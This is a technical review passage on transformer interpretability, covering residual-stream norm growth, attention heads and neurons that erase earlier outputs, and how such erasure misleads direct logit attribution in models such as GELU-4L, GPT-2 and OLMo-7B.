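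- **Weights.** The sizes of the heads' value-output matrices, with the learned scales of normalisation multiplied in, grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention layers' outputs.
- **Random inputs.** Random vectors of standard size, fed into each MLP layer, produced outputs that grew at the same rate as the real ones between blocks 30 and 43.

Both results suggest that much of the growth is built into the weights, but the match is rough. The heads' matrices gave outputs about five times too large when applied to random vectors, and the MLP layers' outputs were also much larger than on real text. No single set of MLP weights grew at the expected rate. Part of the growth came from the share of active neurons, which rose through the first half of the network.

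The analysis suggests that training produces the growth because of the scale problem. To cancel an old feature, a layer has to predict σ, but to overshadow it, each layer only has to write slightly larger vectors than the one before. This explanation is a guess, and there are at least two others.

One possible explanation for the growth is simple accumulation. Figliolia and Millidge show that if the embedding and all outputs had the same length and were orthogonal, the stream's norm after $l$ layers would be proportional to $\sqrt{1+l}$. From block 5 to block 41, with two layers per block, the norm would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{83/11}$, or 2.7. If all the outputs pointed the same way, the factor would be 83/11, or 7.5. The observed factor of 4.9 lies between these, so its size alone isn't evidence of a special mechanism. But neither kind of accumulation would produce constant percentage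 growth per block, and neither explains why the outputs themselves grow.

*Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the other explanation, which is competition. As the stream's norm grows, a layer needs a larger output to change the stream's direction, so later layers learn to write larger vectors. As a side effect, earlier outputs make up a smaller share of the stream. The growth curves fit this explanation as well as the first one.

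Most training setups also discourage growth through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The norm still grew in several families of models trained with weight decay. However, training code often exempts the learned scales of normalisation from the penalty, so a layer may be able to enlarge its outputs with little added penalty.

### When the norm falls

In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm decreased over part of the network. For a layer that adds $\delta$ to the stream $x$,

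$$\lVert x + \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\,x \cdot \delta + \lVert \delta \rVert^2 ,$$

so the norm falls only if $x \cdot \delta$ is less than $-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2$. The layer's output has to point against the stream strongly enough to outweigh its own length. Some cancellation must therefore have taken place, and these models apparently predicted the scale well enough to do it. This doesn't show what they cancelled. A few entries of the stream can account for much of its length, so a falling norm might reflect the removal of one oversized entry and no used information at all.

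Many models start every text with the same marker. Attention at that first position has no earlier positions to read from, so the residual stream there is the same for every text, and so is σ. In GPT-2 XL, the norm at the first position rose sharply in the first layers and then followed a different course from the norm at all other positions. Exact cancellation is easy at the first position, so measurements of deletion that include it can misrepresent the other positions.

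### How far back the layers read

If growth drowns out old outputs, a model should work almost as well when its layers don't receive them. An informal experiment on GPT-2 XL tested this by giving each layer only the sum of the outputs from the previous $k$ layers. The model's effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ that leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged.

With a very short horizon, the loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. It fell smoothly as the horizon increased, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, an output loses about a third of its relative strength after 10 layers and two thirds after 25. Outputs 10 to 25 layers old evidently still mattered, so the growth weakens old information without making it negligible. GPT-2 small seemed to have no horizon shorter than its full depth.

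An important flaw in the experiment is that increasing $k$ also restricts fewer layers, which accounts for part of the improvement. A horizon of 25, for example, changes nothing for the first 25 layers, because they have no older outputs to remove. Cutting terms out of the sum also changes σ and gives the layers inputs unlike any in training, which probably makes old outputs look more important than they are.

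*Attention Residuals* avoids the second difficulty by training models with the restriction from the start. In one variant, each layer read a weighted mixture of only the last eight outputs and the embedding. This model, with 16 blocks (32 layers), reached a loss of 1.764, about the same as the 1.766 of an ordinary transformer. When each layer could read all earlier outputs, the loss was 1.737.

A model can thus do without direct access to most old outputs if it is trained that way, presumably because later layers pass on what is still needed. But old outputs do contain something useful, since access to them lowered the loss by another 0.027. The learned mixtures gave the most weight to the immediately preceding output, and the embedding kept some weight throughout the network. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the restricted model could also adjust the weights on the eight outputs it received,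 so its equal loss doesn't prove that an ordinary transformer makes no use of older outputs.

### Which outputs drown in newer models

*LayerRoPE* (2026) says it is well known that the stream's norm grows with depth in models that normalise only the layers' inputs. In a 48-billion-parameter model with 27 blocks, *Attention Residuals* found that the blocks' outputs grew steadily with depth. When layers instead took weighted mixtures of earlier groups of outputs, the growth restarted with each group and stayed bounded. The modified model also matched or beat the ordinary one on every benchmark tested.

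Figliolia and Millidge report norms up to 120 times larger in ordinary models than in their own design, which had the lower loss. A transformer therefore doesn't need large norms to cope with old information. Outputs still fade somewhat in their design, because each layer's contribution slightly increases the stream's norm.

In Llama 3.1 70B, unlike in GPT-2 XL, the stream grew faster than the layers' outputs, which matters for the drowning-out explanation. Csordás and colleagues measured the length of each layer's output relative to the stream on ten school mathematics problems. This relative length was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Qwen 3 models were less consistent. The decline was much weaker in the 14-billion-parameter version, and in the 32-billion one the late layers contributed more than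 the early ones.

In the second half of Llama, most new outputs are too small to drown out what is already in the stream, and the accumulated stream drowns them out instead. Small outputs also limit deletion, because to erase a feature completely, a layer has to write a vector at least as long as that feature's part of the stream. A layer whose output is 5% as long as the stream, for example, can't fully erase a feature that accounts for more than 5% of the stream's length.

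## Attention heads that erase an earlier head's output

The clearest causal evidence for erasure comes from GELU-4L, a small language model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. It has four blocks with eight attention heads each and a stream of width 512. Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, four fifths of them web text and the rest Python code. In a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Janiak and colleagues measured how long each component's output lasts in the model's stream, then focused on the most striking case, head 0.2 (head 2 of block 0). Because they picked this head for its result, the study shows that erasure can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

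### A projection ratio by hand

The projection ratio of a stream $x$ on an output $b$ is $x \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$. Suppose a position's embedding is (1, −2, 4) and an early head adds $b$ = (2, 1, 0), whose squared length is 5. The embedding is orthogonal to $b$, so the ratio starts at 0. After the head writes, the stream is (3, −1, 4). Its dot product with $b$ is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the ratio is 5/5 = 1.

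A later head adds (−2, −0.5, 1), whose ratio on $b$ is −4.5/5 = −0.9. The stream becomes (1, −1.5, 5), with a ratio of 0.1, so by this measure the head has removed 90% of $b$.

The later head did not write an exact negative of $b$. A component that reads only the first entry now gets nothing from $b$, because −2 cancels 2, but one that reads only the second entry still gets half of what $b$ put there. The ratio is an average over the entries of $b$, weighted by their squares. The third entry has also grown by 1, and if the later head computed that 1 from $b$, some of the information has moved to the third entry. A ratio near zero therefore means little is left along $b$ as a whole, but the information may survive in other directions.

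### What happened to head 0.2

On 300 random samples of training text, the median ratio for head 0.2's output was about 1 just after the head wrote it and stayed close to 1 through the end of block 1. It fell to 0.12 after block 2's attention layer. Six of that layer's eight heads, 2.2 to 2.7, consistently wrote against head 0.2's output, and the median ratio for their summed outputs was −0.907.

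This erasure is not very precise. In the middle half of cases, the six heads removed between 70% and 113% of the output. In another quarter, they removed more than 113%, leaving a remainder with the opposite sign. If errors in predicting the stream's scale were the only cause of this variation, the scale would have to differ by a factor of 1.6 between the 70% and 113% cases. That seems too much if stream norms within a layer cluster as tightly as researchers later reported. According to an informal early write-up of the experiment, most of the variation comes from position in the text, and little from differences between texts.

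### Cutting the connection

The six heads could have written vectors that oppose $b$ without reading $b$. Head 0.2's output seems to depend mainly on position and very little on the words. A later head could therefore produce a matching negative vector from another source of position information, such as the position embedding, and its projection ratio would look the same.

Janiak and colleagues ruled this out with the test described earlier, subtracting head 0.2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values. The heads' queries and keys still came from the ordinary stream, so their attention weights did not change. All other components in the first two blocks worked as before. Leaving aside the small effect on normalisation, this takes away exactly one part of each head's output at position $i$:

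$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \frac{b_j}{\sigma_j} ,$$

where $b_j$ is what head 0.2 wrote at position $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the scale of the stream there.

In the altered run, the ratio after block 2's attention layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the median ratios of the individual heads went to about zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that around 85% of the erasure in this layer depends on the connection they cut. The heads subtract head 0.2's output because they read it. The ratio also fell further after block 2 in this run, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that later components contribute to the erasure.

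The experiment gives less evidence about why the model does this. Janiak and colleagues define erasure to include a middle step, in which other components use the output before it is removed. The MLP layer of block 0 and both layers of block 1 could have used it, but the study does not identify any component that did. It also does not track what later components write into the cleared direction, if anything.

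### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Once the learned scales of the final normalisation are part of the unembedding, the logit of token $t$ is, apart from constants,

$$\ell_t = \frac{u_t \cdot x_L}{\sigma} = \frac{u_t \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_i \frac{u_t \cdot \delta_i}{\sigma} ,$$

where $x_L$ is the final stream, σ is its scale and $u_t$ is the unembedding direction of the token. Direct logit attribution credits component $i$ with its own term, $u_t \cdot \delta_i / \sigma$. To compare two candidate tokens, one uses the difference of their unembedding directions instead of $u_t$. The result is a contribution to the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

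The method takes little compute and is still in use. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's term by the position the head read from, to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next token.

A component's term may not equal its effect, because later components may cancel part of it. Janiak and colleagues measured this cancellation on 30 text samples, using the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position. They compared head 0.2's term with the part of the erasing heads' term that comes from reading head 0.2. The correlation was −0.70 and the slope of the best-fitting line was −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled about 0.61 of every unit of logit difference credited to head 0.2, on average. They reduced the output itself by more, 90.7%, possibly because a pair of tokens picks out only one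 direction, and the cancellation can be weaker along that direction than along $b$ as a whole, as it was for the second entry in the projection-ratio example.

Ordinary use of the method would barely reveal the problem. When the early write-up compared head 0.2 with the erasing heads' entire output, the correlation was only −0.16. These heads probably have many other functions, whose effects on the logits hide the cancellation.

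### Four misleading prompts

To show how an analysis could go wrong, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding directions line up with what head 0.2 usually writes. They chose four and wrote a prompt for each in which the token is the natural continuation:

| Prompt | Model's first choice | Second choice | Logit difference | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 | 2.9 |
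| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| A Python class definition, then "def" on the next line | `__` | get | 3.02 | 20 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 | 2.6 |

Direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 significant credit for the first choice in all four prompts. Someone who saw only the cupboard prompt might conclude that the head computes opposites.

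Janiak and colleagues then replaced head 0.2's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length. The head's attributed support for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, and the same was true of the other three prompts. When they did this to the heads with the highest attributed contributions in each prompt, those contributions changed greatly. Head 0.2's apparent contribution therefore did not depend on the cupboard, the university or the church.

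This test alone doesn't prove that the head has no effect on the prediction. A head that always raises the logit of " bottom" by the same amount would also pass, even though it makes " bottom" more likely. The erasure measured earlier is evidence against a large constant effect, since most of the head's output never reaches the unembedding. Deleting the head's output from the stream and recording the model's actual logits on these prompts would have settled the question more directly.

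### Checking an attribution by intervening

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. A head that always appears to support " bottom" scores positively when " bottom" is correct and negatively when " top" is, so its average is near zero. They also recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which means replacing a component's activations with those from another run and then running the rest of the model. Patching also measures indirect effects, including any erasure the component triggers.

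Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, adopted the second precaution. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and treated each neuron, and each of the 64 entries in a head's value vector, as a separate component. This gives 46,080 components. Removing those with the largest attributed contributions at one position lowered the predicted token's logit by much less than the attributions added up to:

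| Components removed | Actual fall in the logit, as a share of the predicted fall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

Oskin attributes the missing half to self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for the one removed. Erasure would leave the same kind of gap, because once a component is removed, later components have none of its output to erase, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Erasure seems less likely to be the main cause, because the components with large attributions tend to be late in the network, where few later layers could erase their output. In the released GPT-2 small, 67% of them are in the last quarter of the blocks.

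Oskin also finds that, in this model, the attributed contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of 20 times the net contribution in its favour. This is not by itself evidence of widespread erasure, because accidental overlaps would also produce heavy cancellation. If 46,080 components each contributed +1 or −1 at random, about 23,000 would be negative, while the net sum would typically be about $\sqrt{46{,}080}$, or 215. The negative terms would then add up to about 100 times the net without any component responding to another.

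Normalisation causes a further error, unrelated to erasure. Direct logit attribution uses the scale σ from the original run, but removing a component changes the final stream and therefore σ. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that this makes the attributions of GPT-2 small's heads differ from their true direct effects by about 50% on average. To reduce this error, Oskin measures the margin between the predicted token and its highest-scoring alternative, which cancels any change that shifts all logits equally. With raw logits, the ratio of actual to predicted effect in the released GPT-2 was negative.

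### Negative eigenvalues

Janiak and colleagues identified the erasing heads from their outputs. Elhage and colleagues suggested identifying such heads by their attention to the current position and the large negative eigenvalues of their value-output matrix $M = W_O W_V$. This would be much quicker to check, because computing the eigenvalues requires only the weights.

A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. If a head attends only to its own position, it changes an amount $c$ of $v$ to $c(1 + \lambda/\sigma)$. This is the same change the deleting neuron described earlier makes, with $\lambda$ in place of $-a$. The deletion is complete when $\lambda = -\sigma$.

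This works for the eigenvectors themselves, but the stream usually contains a mixture of them, and they need not be orthogonal. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

whose eigenvalues, −1 and −2, are both negative. If the stream is (1, 1) and σ is 1, the head adds (3, −2) and the stream becomes (4, −1). Its dot product with the original (1, 1) has risen from 2 to 3, so a head whose eigenvalues are all negative has strengthened what it read. Elhage and colleagues point out the corresponding problem for copying heads, which they detect by positive eigenvalues. They consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof.

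Some negative eigenvalues are also to be expected by chance, because a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. A common summary is therefore the eigenvalue score,

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|} ,$$

which is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative.

Even a score close to −1 isn't enough to determine what a head is for. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) analyzes small models that continue a sequence of vectors, each of which is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus a constant. Some heads in the second layer have a value-output matrix that resembles a negative identity matrix, which would be ideal for deletion. They attend to the current position and every second position before it, and subtract what they find there. This subtraction is part of calculating the next vector, so it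 has a use other than freeing space in the residual stream.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) provides an even simpler counterexample. Its model has a single layer with two heads and predicts which of two names comes next. One head adds up evidence for both names. The other has eigenvalues with negative real parts and suppresses the wrong name, but it can't be erasing an earlier head's output because there is no earlier layer.

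A head can also erase without attending to the current position. Suppose an early head writes the same vector $b$ at every position, and a later head has $Mb = -\sigma b$. The later head's attention weights add up to one, so if $\sigma$ is similar everywhere, it subtracts $b$ in full no matter where it attends. Head 0.2's output varies with position, so this would apply to it only roughly, for example if that output changes slowly along the text. A search limited to heads that attend to the current position could miss these erasers.

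### Tracing features in GPT-2 small

An output vector may combine several pieces of information, so another approach is to follow single features. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* takes this approach using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The author placed one at every layer of GPT-2 small and, for a fixed prompt, set the features to zero one at a time, recording how the features at the next layer changed and keeping only the strongest effects. The resulting graph shows which features sustain, create or suppress which others.

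The main example is "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small continues with a closing bracket 82% of the time. The method produced four graphs: one of features for text inside brackets, two of features for words beginning with C, and one of features for acronyms. One of the C-word graphs strongly raises two features in layer 11, and the acronym graph strongly lowers the same two. This is the kind of event the author means in saying that one can see where the model adds a guess about the next token and where it removes that guess.

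The author tested the interpretations by deleting each group of features in a new prompt, and in a control run deleted the same number of other features from the same layers:

| Features deleted | Expected continuation | Probability before | Fall, in percentage points | Fall in the control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | `)` in a sentence about Lisp | 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| Acronyms | "DI" after "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |
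| C-words, first graph | "NET" after "a new report from C" | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second graph | the same | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The results for brackets and acronyms are convincing. For the C-words, the control damaged the top prediction as much as the real deletion did. The first C-word graph gets some support from other continuations, such as "iti" (as in "Citi"), which fell by 10.4 points, compared with 1.9 in the control. The second graph did no better than its control on that continuation either.

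The author reports that two broader checks failed. Deleting every feature outside the graphs ruined the output. Deleting the graphs' features while the model processed random web text, where they should be irrelevant, still changed the predictions in a seemingly random way.

The study is at best suggestive evidence for erasure. An effect from one feature to the next shows that a layer responded to the first by lowering the second, but not which head or neuron did so, or how much of the earlier content it removed. The layer might also have written less of the second feature instead of erasing any of it. If the acronym features do remove the C-word features, the deletion would be conditional, because they remove a guess that the context has made less plausible.

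### Larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the GELU-4L experiment in a larger model. Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one model and one head, and the early write-up listed looking for the same behaviour in other models as future work. The method would need little change, since it only requires recording each component's output, computing ratios, and cutting one connection at a time, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads to check, compared with 32 in GELU-4L.

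Oskin's study covers eighteen models with up to 7 billion parameters and cites the GELU-4L result, but it doesn't test whether any head erases another's output. It does report a related measurement from the model with GPT-2 small's architecture. A vector added to the stream before the second block keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the time it reaches the unembedding, while one added in the last third of the network keeps up to eight tenths.

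Either widespread erasure of early outputs or a gradual rotation of the stream would explain this. A layer that moves content from direction $u$ to direction $v$ adds $-u + v$ for every unit of $u$. The projection ratio on $u$ then falls to zero, but a later component can still read the same information along $v$. Oskin found that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for about 74% of what a layer adds, measured by length, and that a pure rotation accounts for 63%. Much of the apparent loss in this model may therefore be information that layers have moved to another direction.

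## Neurons that write against what they read

Janiak and colleagues needed hundreds of text samples and an altered run of the model to show that six heads erase one earlier output. For neurons, a much quicker first check is to compute the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights and look for strongly negative values. This took Gerstner and Schütze less than a minute per model, compared with about 25 hours to record when a single model's neurons are most active.

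In a stream of width 4,096, even a cosine of −0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance. It is harder to tell from the cosine whether the neuron deletes anything.

### How much a cosine can tell

Take an ordinary neuron with an input weight $u$ of length one and an output weight of length $a$, and let $\rho$ be their cosine similarity. One part of the output weight lies along $u$ and the rest lies along some direction $v$ at right angles to it. If the stream contains an amount $c$ of $u$ and has scale σ, and the neuron passes on its input unchanged, it adds

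$$\frac{a\,c}{\sigma}\left(\rho\,u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;v\right) .$$

With a negative $\rho$, the neuron deletes everything along $u$ when $a = \sigma/|\rho|$. It then also writes $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/|\rho|$ times as much along $v$:

| Cosine similarity | New content along $v$ for each unit deleted |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 1.73 |
| −0.1 | 9.95 |

A later component that reads $v$ can recover $c$ from it. A neuron simply removes information only if the cosine between its input and output weights is close to −1. At a cosine of −0.5, it mostly writes the information in a different direction.

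A cosine of zero doesn't rule out deletion either. Suppose a neuron has input weight (1, 1) and output weight (−1, 1), which are orthogonal. If the stream is (1, 0) and σ is 1, the neuron reads 1 and adds (−1, 1), so the stream becomes (0, 1). The neuron has removed a feature stored in the first entry from that entry, but the test would not have flagged the neuron.

### The frequently active neurons of GPT-2

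Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the test to retrained versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and to Pythia-160M. They mainly wanted to know whether models trained from different random starting weights develop the same neurons. They also recorded how often each neuron's activation is above zero and compared this with the cosine between its input and output weights.

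Almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and these neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network. The cosines between input and output weights range from about −0.8 to +0.8, so "nearly opposite" means an angle of up to about 143 degrees. A neuron at that limit still writes 0.75 units of new content for each unit it deletes. Gurnee and colleagues list these results among several mysteries at the end of their paper and don't propose an explanation.

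Deletion is one possible explanation for neurons that are active very often and have a negative cosine similarity between their input and output weights. A single ordinary neuron has to be active nearly all the time to remove both positive and negative content along a direction, so neurons that clear a direction at every position should have both properties. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not switch these neurons off, so it isn't known what the model would lose without them.

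The frequently active neurons also differ from one training run to the next. Gurnee and colleagues correlated each neuron's activations over 100 million tokens with those of neurons in four other models, trained from different starting weights, to find its best match in each. They then subtracted the best correlation they would get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together. Only 1–5% of all neurons had a clear match by this standard, and the frequently active ones scored low.

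Despite the low scores, different training runs may delete the same information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that individual neurons matter because the activation function applies to each one separately. Without it, one could rotate the neurons among themselves and get the same output. The activation function barely changes the value of a neuron that is always well above zero, so rotating a group of such neurons would barely change the output. For example, suppose one model has two neurons that delete along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two that delete along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), all equally strongly. Both pairs remove the same share of everything in the plane, yet no neuron in the first model matches one in the second. One would therefore expect low scores if training determines what a group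 of neurons deletes but leaves to chance which direction each neuron deletes.

### Six classes of gated neurons

A gated neuron has three weights and therefore three cosines instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze sort such neurons by two of them. The cosine between linear input and output can be at least 0.5, at most −0.5, or in between. For the cosine between gate and output, they ask only whether its magnitude exceeds 0.5, because its sign has no meaning by itself. This gives six classes, shown here with their sizes in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data:

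| Class | Linear input and output | Gate and output | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | similar or opposite | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | neither | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite | similar or opposite | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | neither | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | neither | similar or opposite | 23,942 | 6.8% |
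| Orthogonal output | neither | neither | 192,377 | 54.6% |

The earlier gated neuron, with a gate for verbs and a linear input for *review*, is a conditional enrichment neuron if its output weight also points towards *review*. When a verb is expected, it strengthens any existing signal for or against *review* in the residual stream. If the output weight points the opposite way, the neuron is a conditional depletion neuron and weakens that signal instead. In the plain enrichment and depletion classes, the gate weight also lies roughly along the output weight, so one direction determines both whether the neuron acts and how strongly.

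A proportional change neuron reverses these roles. Its gate and output concern *review*, and its linear input measures whether a verb is expected. If *review* is present, the neuron adds more of it when a verb is expected and subtracts it otherwise. This subtraction is the kind of conditional deletion Elhage and colleagues had in mind, although the class has a neutral name. In OLMo-7B, the class is nearly twice as large as the two depletion classes combined, so counting only those two could miss a lot of deletion.

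The threshold of 0.5 is permissive, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. A neuron just past it puts only a quarter of its squared output along the direction it reads. Some neurons also fall very close to the threshold. Neuron 29.10900 (block 29, neuron 10,900, both counted from zero) counts as conditional because its gate-output cosine is −0.4992, and a change of 0.001 would make it a plain depletion neuron.

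This neuron shows how misleading the term "depleting" can be. It activates when the stream favors *today* or *nowadays* and disfavors *these*, and it then promotes *these*, presumably because *these days* would fit. The neuron does write against what it reads, but here that means adding a new prediction rather than removing one.

### More enrichment than depletion

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they present as typical, 25% of the neurons write along or against a direction they read. The share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11 of the model's 28 layers. More than 80% of these neurons belong to one class, conditional enrichment.

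The same class dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add facts related to a concept already in the stream, such as *Dublin* for *Ireland*. That would explain why their cosines are well above zero but clearly below 1.

In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input and output weights falls below zero towards the end of the network, so most late neurons write at least slightly against what they read. Only a small group in the last few layers, called depletion neurons, do so strongly. Some models also have conditional depletion neurons in earlier layers. The clearest case is OLMo-1B, where they make up 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

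Across all of OLMo-7B, neurons that strongly reinforce what their linear input reads outnumber those that oppose it by about nine to one. If deleting old information is a major function of neurons, either relatively few of them do it or they do it in ways this test doesn't detect.

### A neuron for the word "again"

Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in detail. Their depletion neuron, 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, has the most strongly opposed weights of the six, with a cosine of −0.85 between its linear input and output weights. Its behaviour is easier to follow if we start with an idealised version.

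Suppose a neuron's gate and linear input weights are both $u$, its output weight is $-0.5u$, and σ is 1. If the stream contains 2 units of $u$, the gate value after Swish is 1.76, the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, and the neuron removes 1.76 units, leaving 0.24. If the stream contains −1 unit, the gate value is −0.27 and the activation is −0.27 × −1 = 0.27, so the neuron adds $-0.13u$ and the stream goes from −1 to −1.13. A depletion neuron of this kind removes positive content but slightly strengthens negative content, because Swish is negative for negative inputs, whereas ReLU is zero.

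In neuron 31.9634, the gate and output weights point away from *again* and the linear input weight points towards it. If all three lay exactly along one line, the neuron would weaken any residual-stream component pointing away from *again* and slightly strengthen any component pointing towards it. Either way, it would make *again* more likely.

To see what it does on real text, Gerstner and Schütze's *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, recorded the signs of its gate and linear input on 20 million tokens:

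| Gate | Linear input | Share of tokens | Effect on *again* | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 67.7% | lowers it | before *meanwhile*, *instead* or *later* |
| positive | negative | 15% with the next row | raises it | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | 15% with the row above | lowers it slightly | no obvious pattern |
| negative | positive | 17.3% | raises it slightly | where *again* fits, as after *once* |

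(*GLUScope* flips the signs of the linear input and output weights. The table keeps those of the 2025 paper.)

At about two thirds of the tokens, the neuron does what its weights seemed to rule out. The gate and linear input weights have a cosine of −0.72, an angle of about 136 degrees, so a randomly oriented stream vector would make both readings positive only 44/360, or 12%, of the time. The actual vectors are evidently far from random, which can't be seen from the weights alone.

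Gerstner and Schütze offer a different interpretation for each of three rows. Before *meanwhile* or *instead*, the neuron may ensure that the model predicts one of these words rather than the similar *again*. When the gate is positive and the linear input negative, the strongest examples have nothing to do with *again*. One is the word *door*, followed by *often*, in a sentence about a doorjamb. The stream may point away from *again* there only because unrelated features overlap with that direction, in which case the neuron would be cancelling interference. In the last row, the stream already contains a weak prediction of *again*, and the neuron strengthens it.

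The neuron reduces both of its readings in only one of the four rows, where the gate is positive and the linear input is negative. This combination occurs at less than 15% of tokens. At the most common combination, the neuron's output lowers the linear input reading but raises the gate reading, so whether this counts as deletion depends on which direction is meant.

The slight strengthening in the last row relies on small negative values of Swish, which researchers had often treated as zero. An experiment in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) suggests that these values matter. It set only the negative inputs to the activation function to zero, and only in a small group of neurons with complicated responses. The models' grammar deteriorated markedly, while control interventions left it largely intact.

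The neuron is in the last of OLMo-7B's 32 blocks, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Removing *again* from the stream there can improve the prediction, but it can't make room for a later head or neuron. Gerstner and Schütze also hand-picked this neuron for its unusually clear effect on particular tokens. Such neurons are concentrated in the last layers, and Gerstner and Schütze say that their interpretations may not carry over to other neurons.

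### Early in GPT-2, late in newer models

Gurnee and colleagues found opposed weights mostly in the first quarter of the network, but in the 12 gated models they are mostly in the later layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that models with gated neurons have quite a different internal structure from older ones. They also cite Voita and colleagues (2024), who found that some early neurons in OPT, a model with ordinary ReLU neurons, detect specific tokens and then suppress them. This finding supports the idea that ungated models delete information in early layers, although Voita and colleagues didn't compare weights.

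The gates are a plausible explanation, but the models that Gurnee and colleagues tested are also older and smaller than all the gated ones, with at most a few hundred million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to the stream and uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and either could leave something for early neurons to remove. Pythia-160M does neither and shows the same pattern, which makes both explanations unlikely. Training two models that differ only in their neurons' gates would show whether the gates are responsible.

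The studies also measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues located the neurons that are active most often, whereas Gerstner and Schütze took the median over all neurons in each layer. A model's early layers could contain a few frequently active neurons with opposed weights and still have a positive median.

Frequently active neurons tend to write against what they read in both GPT-2 and at least one gated model, although the two studies locate most of the opposed weights at opposite ends of the network. *GLUScope* reports a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between a neuron's linear input-output cosine and how often its gate is positive. The published code computes this correlation for block 15, in the middle of the network. An open gate allows a neuron to remove both positive and negative content, much as constant activity does for an ordinary neuron.

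### Switching neurons off

The cosine compares only the directions that a single neuron reads and writes, so it doesn't show whether an earlier component wrote the direction the neuron reads, whether anything used it in between, or how much of it is left afterwards. Neurons in the same layer can also cancel each other. If one reads $u$ and writes $-u$ while another reads $u$ and writes $+u$ equally strongly, the first counts as a depletion neuron even though the layer as a whole deletes nothing.

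A more informative test would be to switch off the depletion neurons and check whether earlier outputs then last longer in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze announced in 2025 that they would switch off neurons to test their ideas about both enrichment and depletion. *GLUScope* supplies activation data instead, and nobody seems to have published the experiment yet.

Some 2026 studies have removed neurons for other reasons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

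If this model depended on large numbers of neurons that each delete a little at every token, removing most of the weak activations should have done more damage. But the experiment does not rule this out. The strongest 7.8% of activations remained, and they may include those of the deleting neurons. Tigges and colleagues also left untouched the one expert that is active at every token, which would be a natural place for neurons that constantly clear the stream.

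Models without experts need many more of their neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the required number was about twenty times as high there. This greater need for neurons leaves much more room for broadly active ones to be useful, though neither study separated neurons by the cosine between their input and output weights.

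### Whether single neurons are the right unit

Researchers moved away from analysing single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of neurons that recur across training runs as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. If that is right, calling neuron 31.9634 a neuron for *again* could hide most of its functions.

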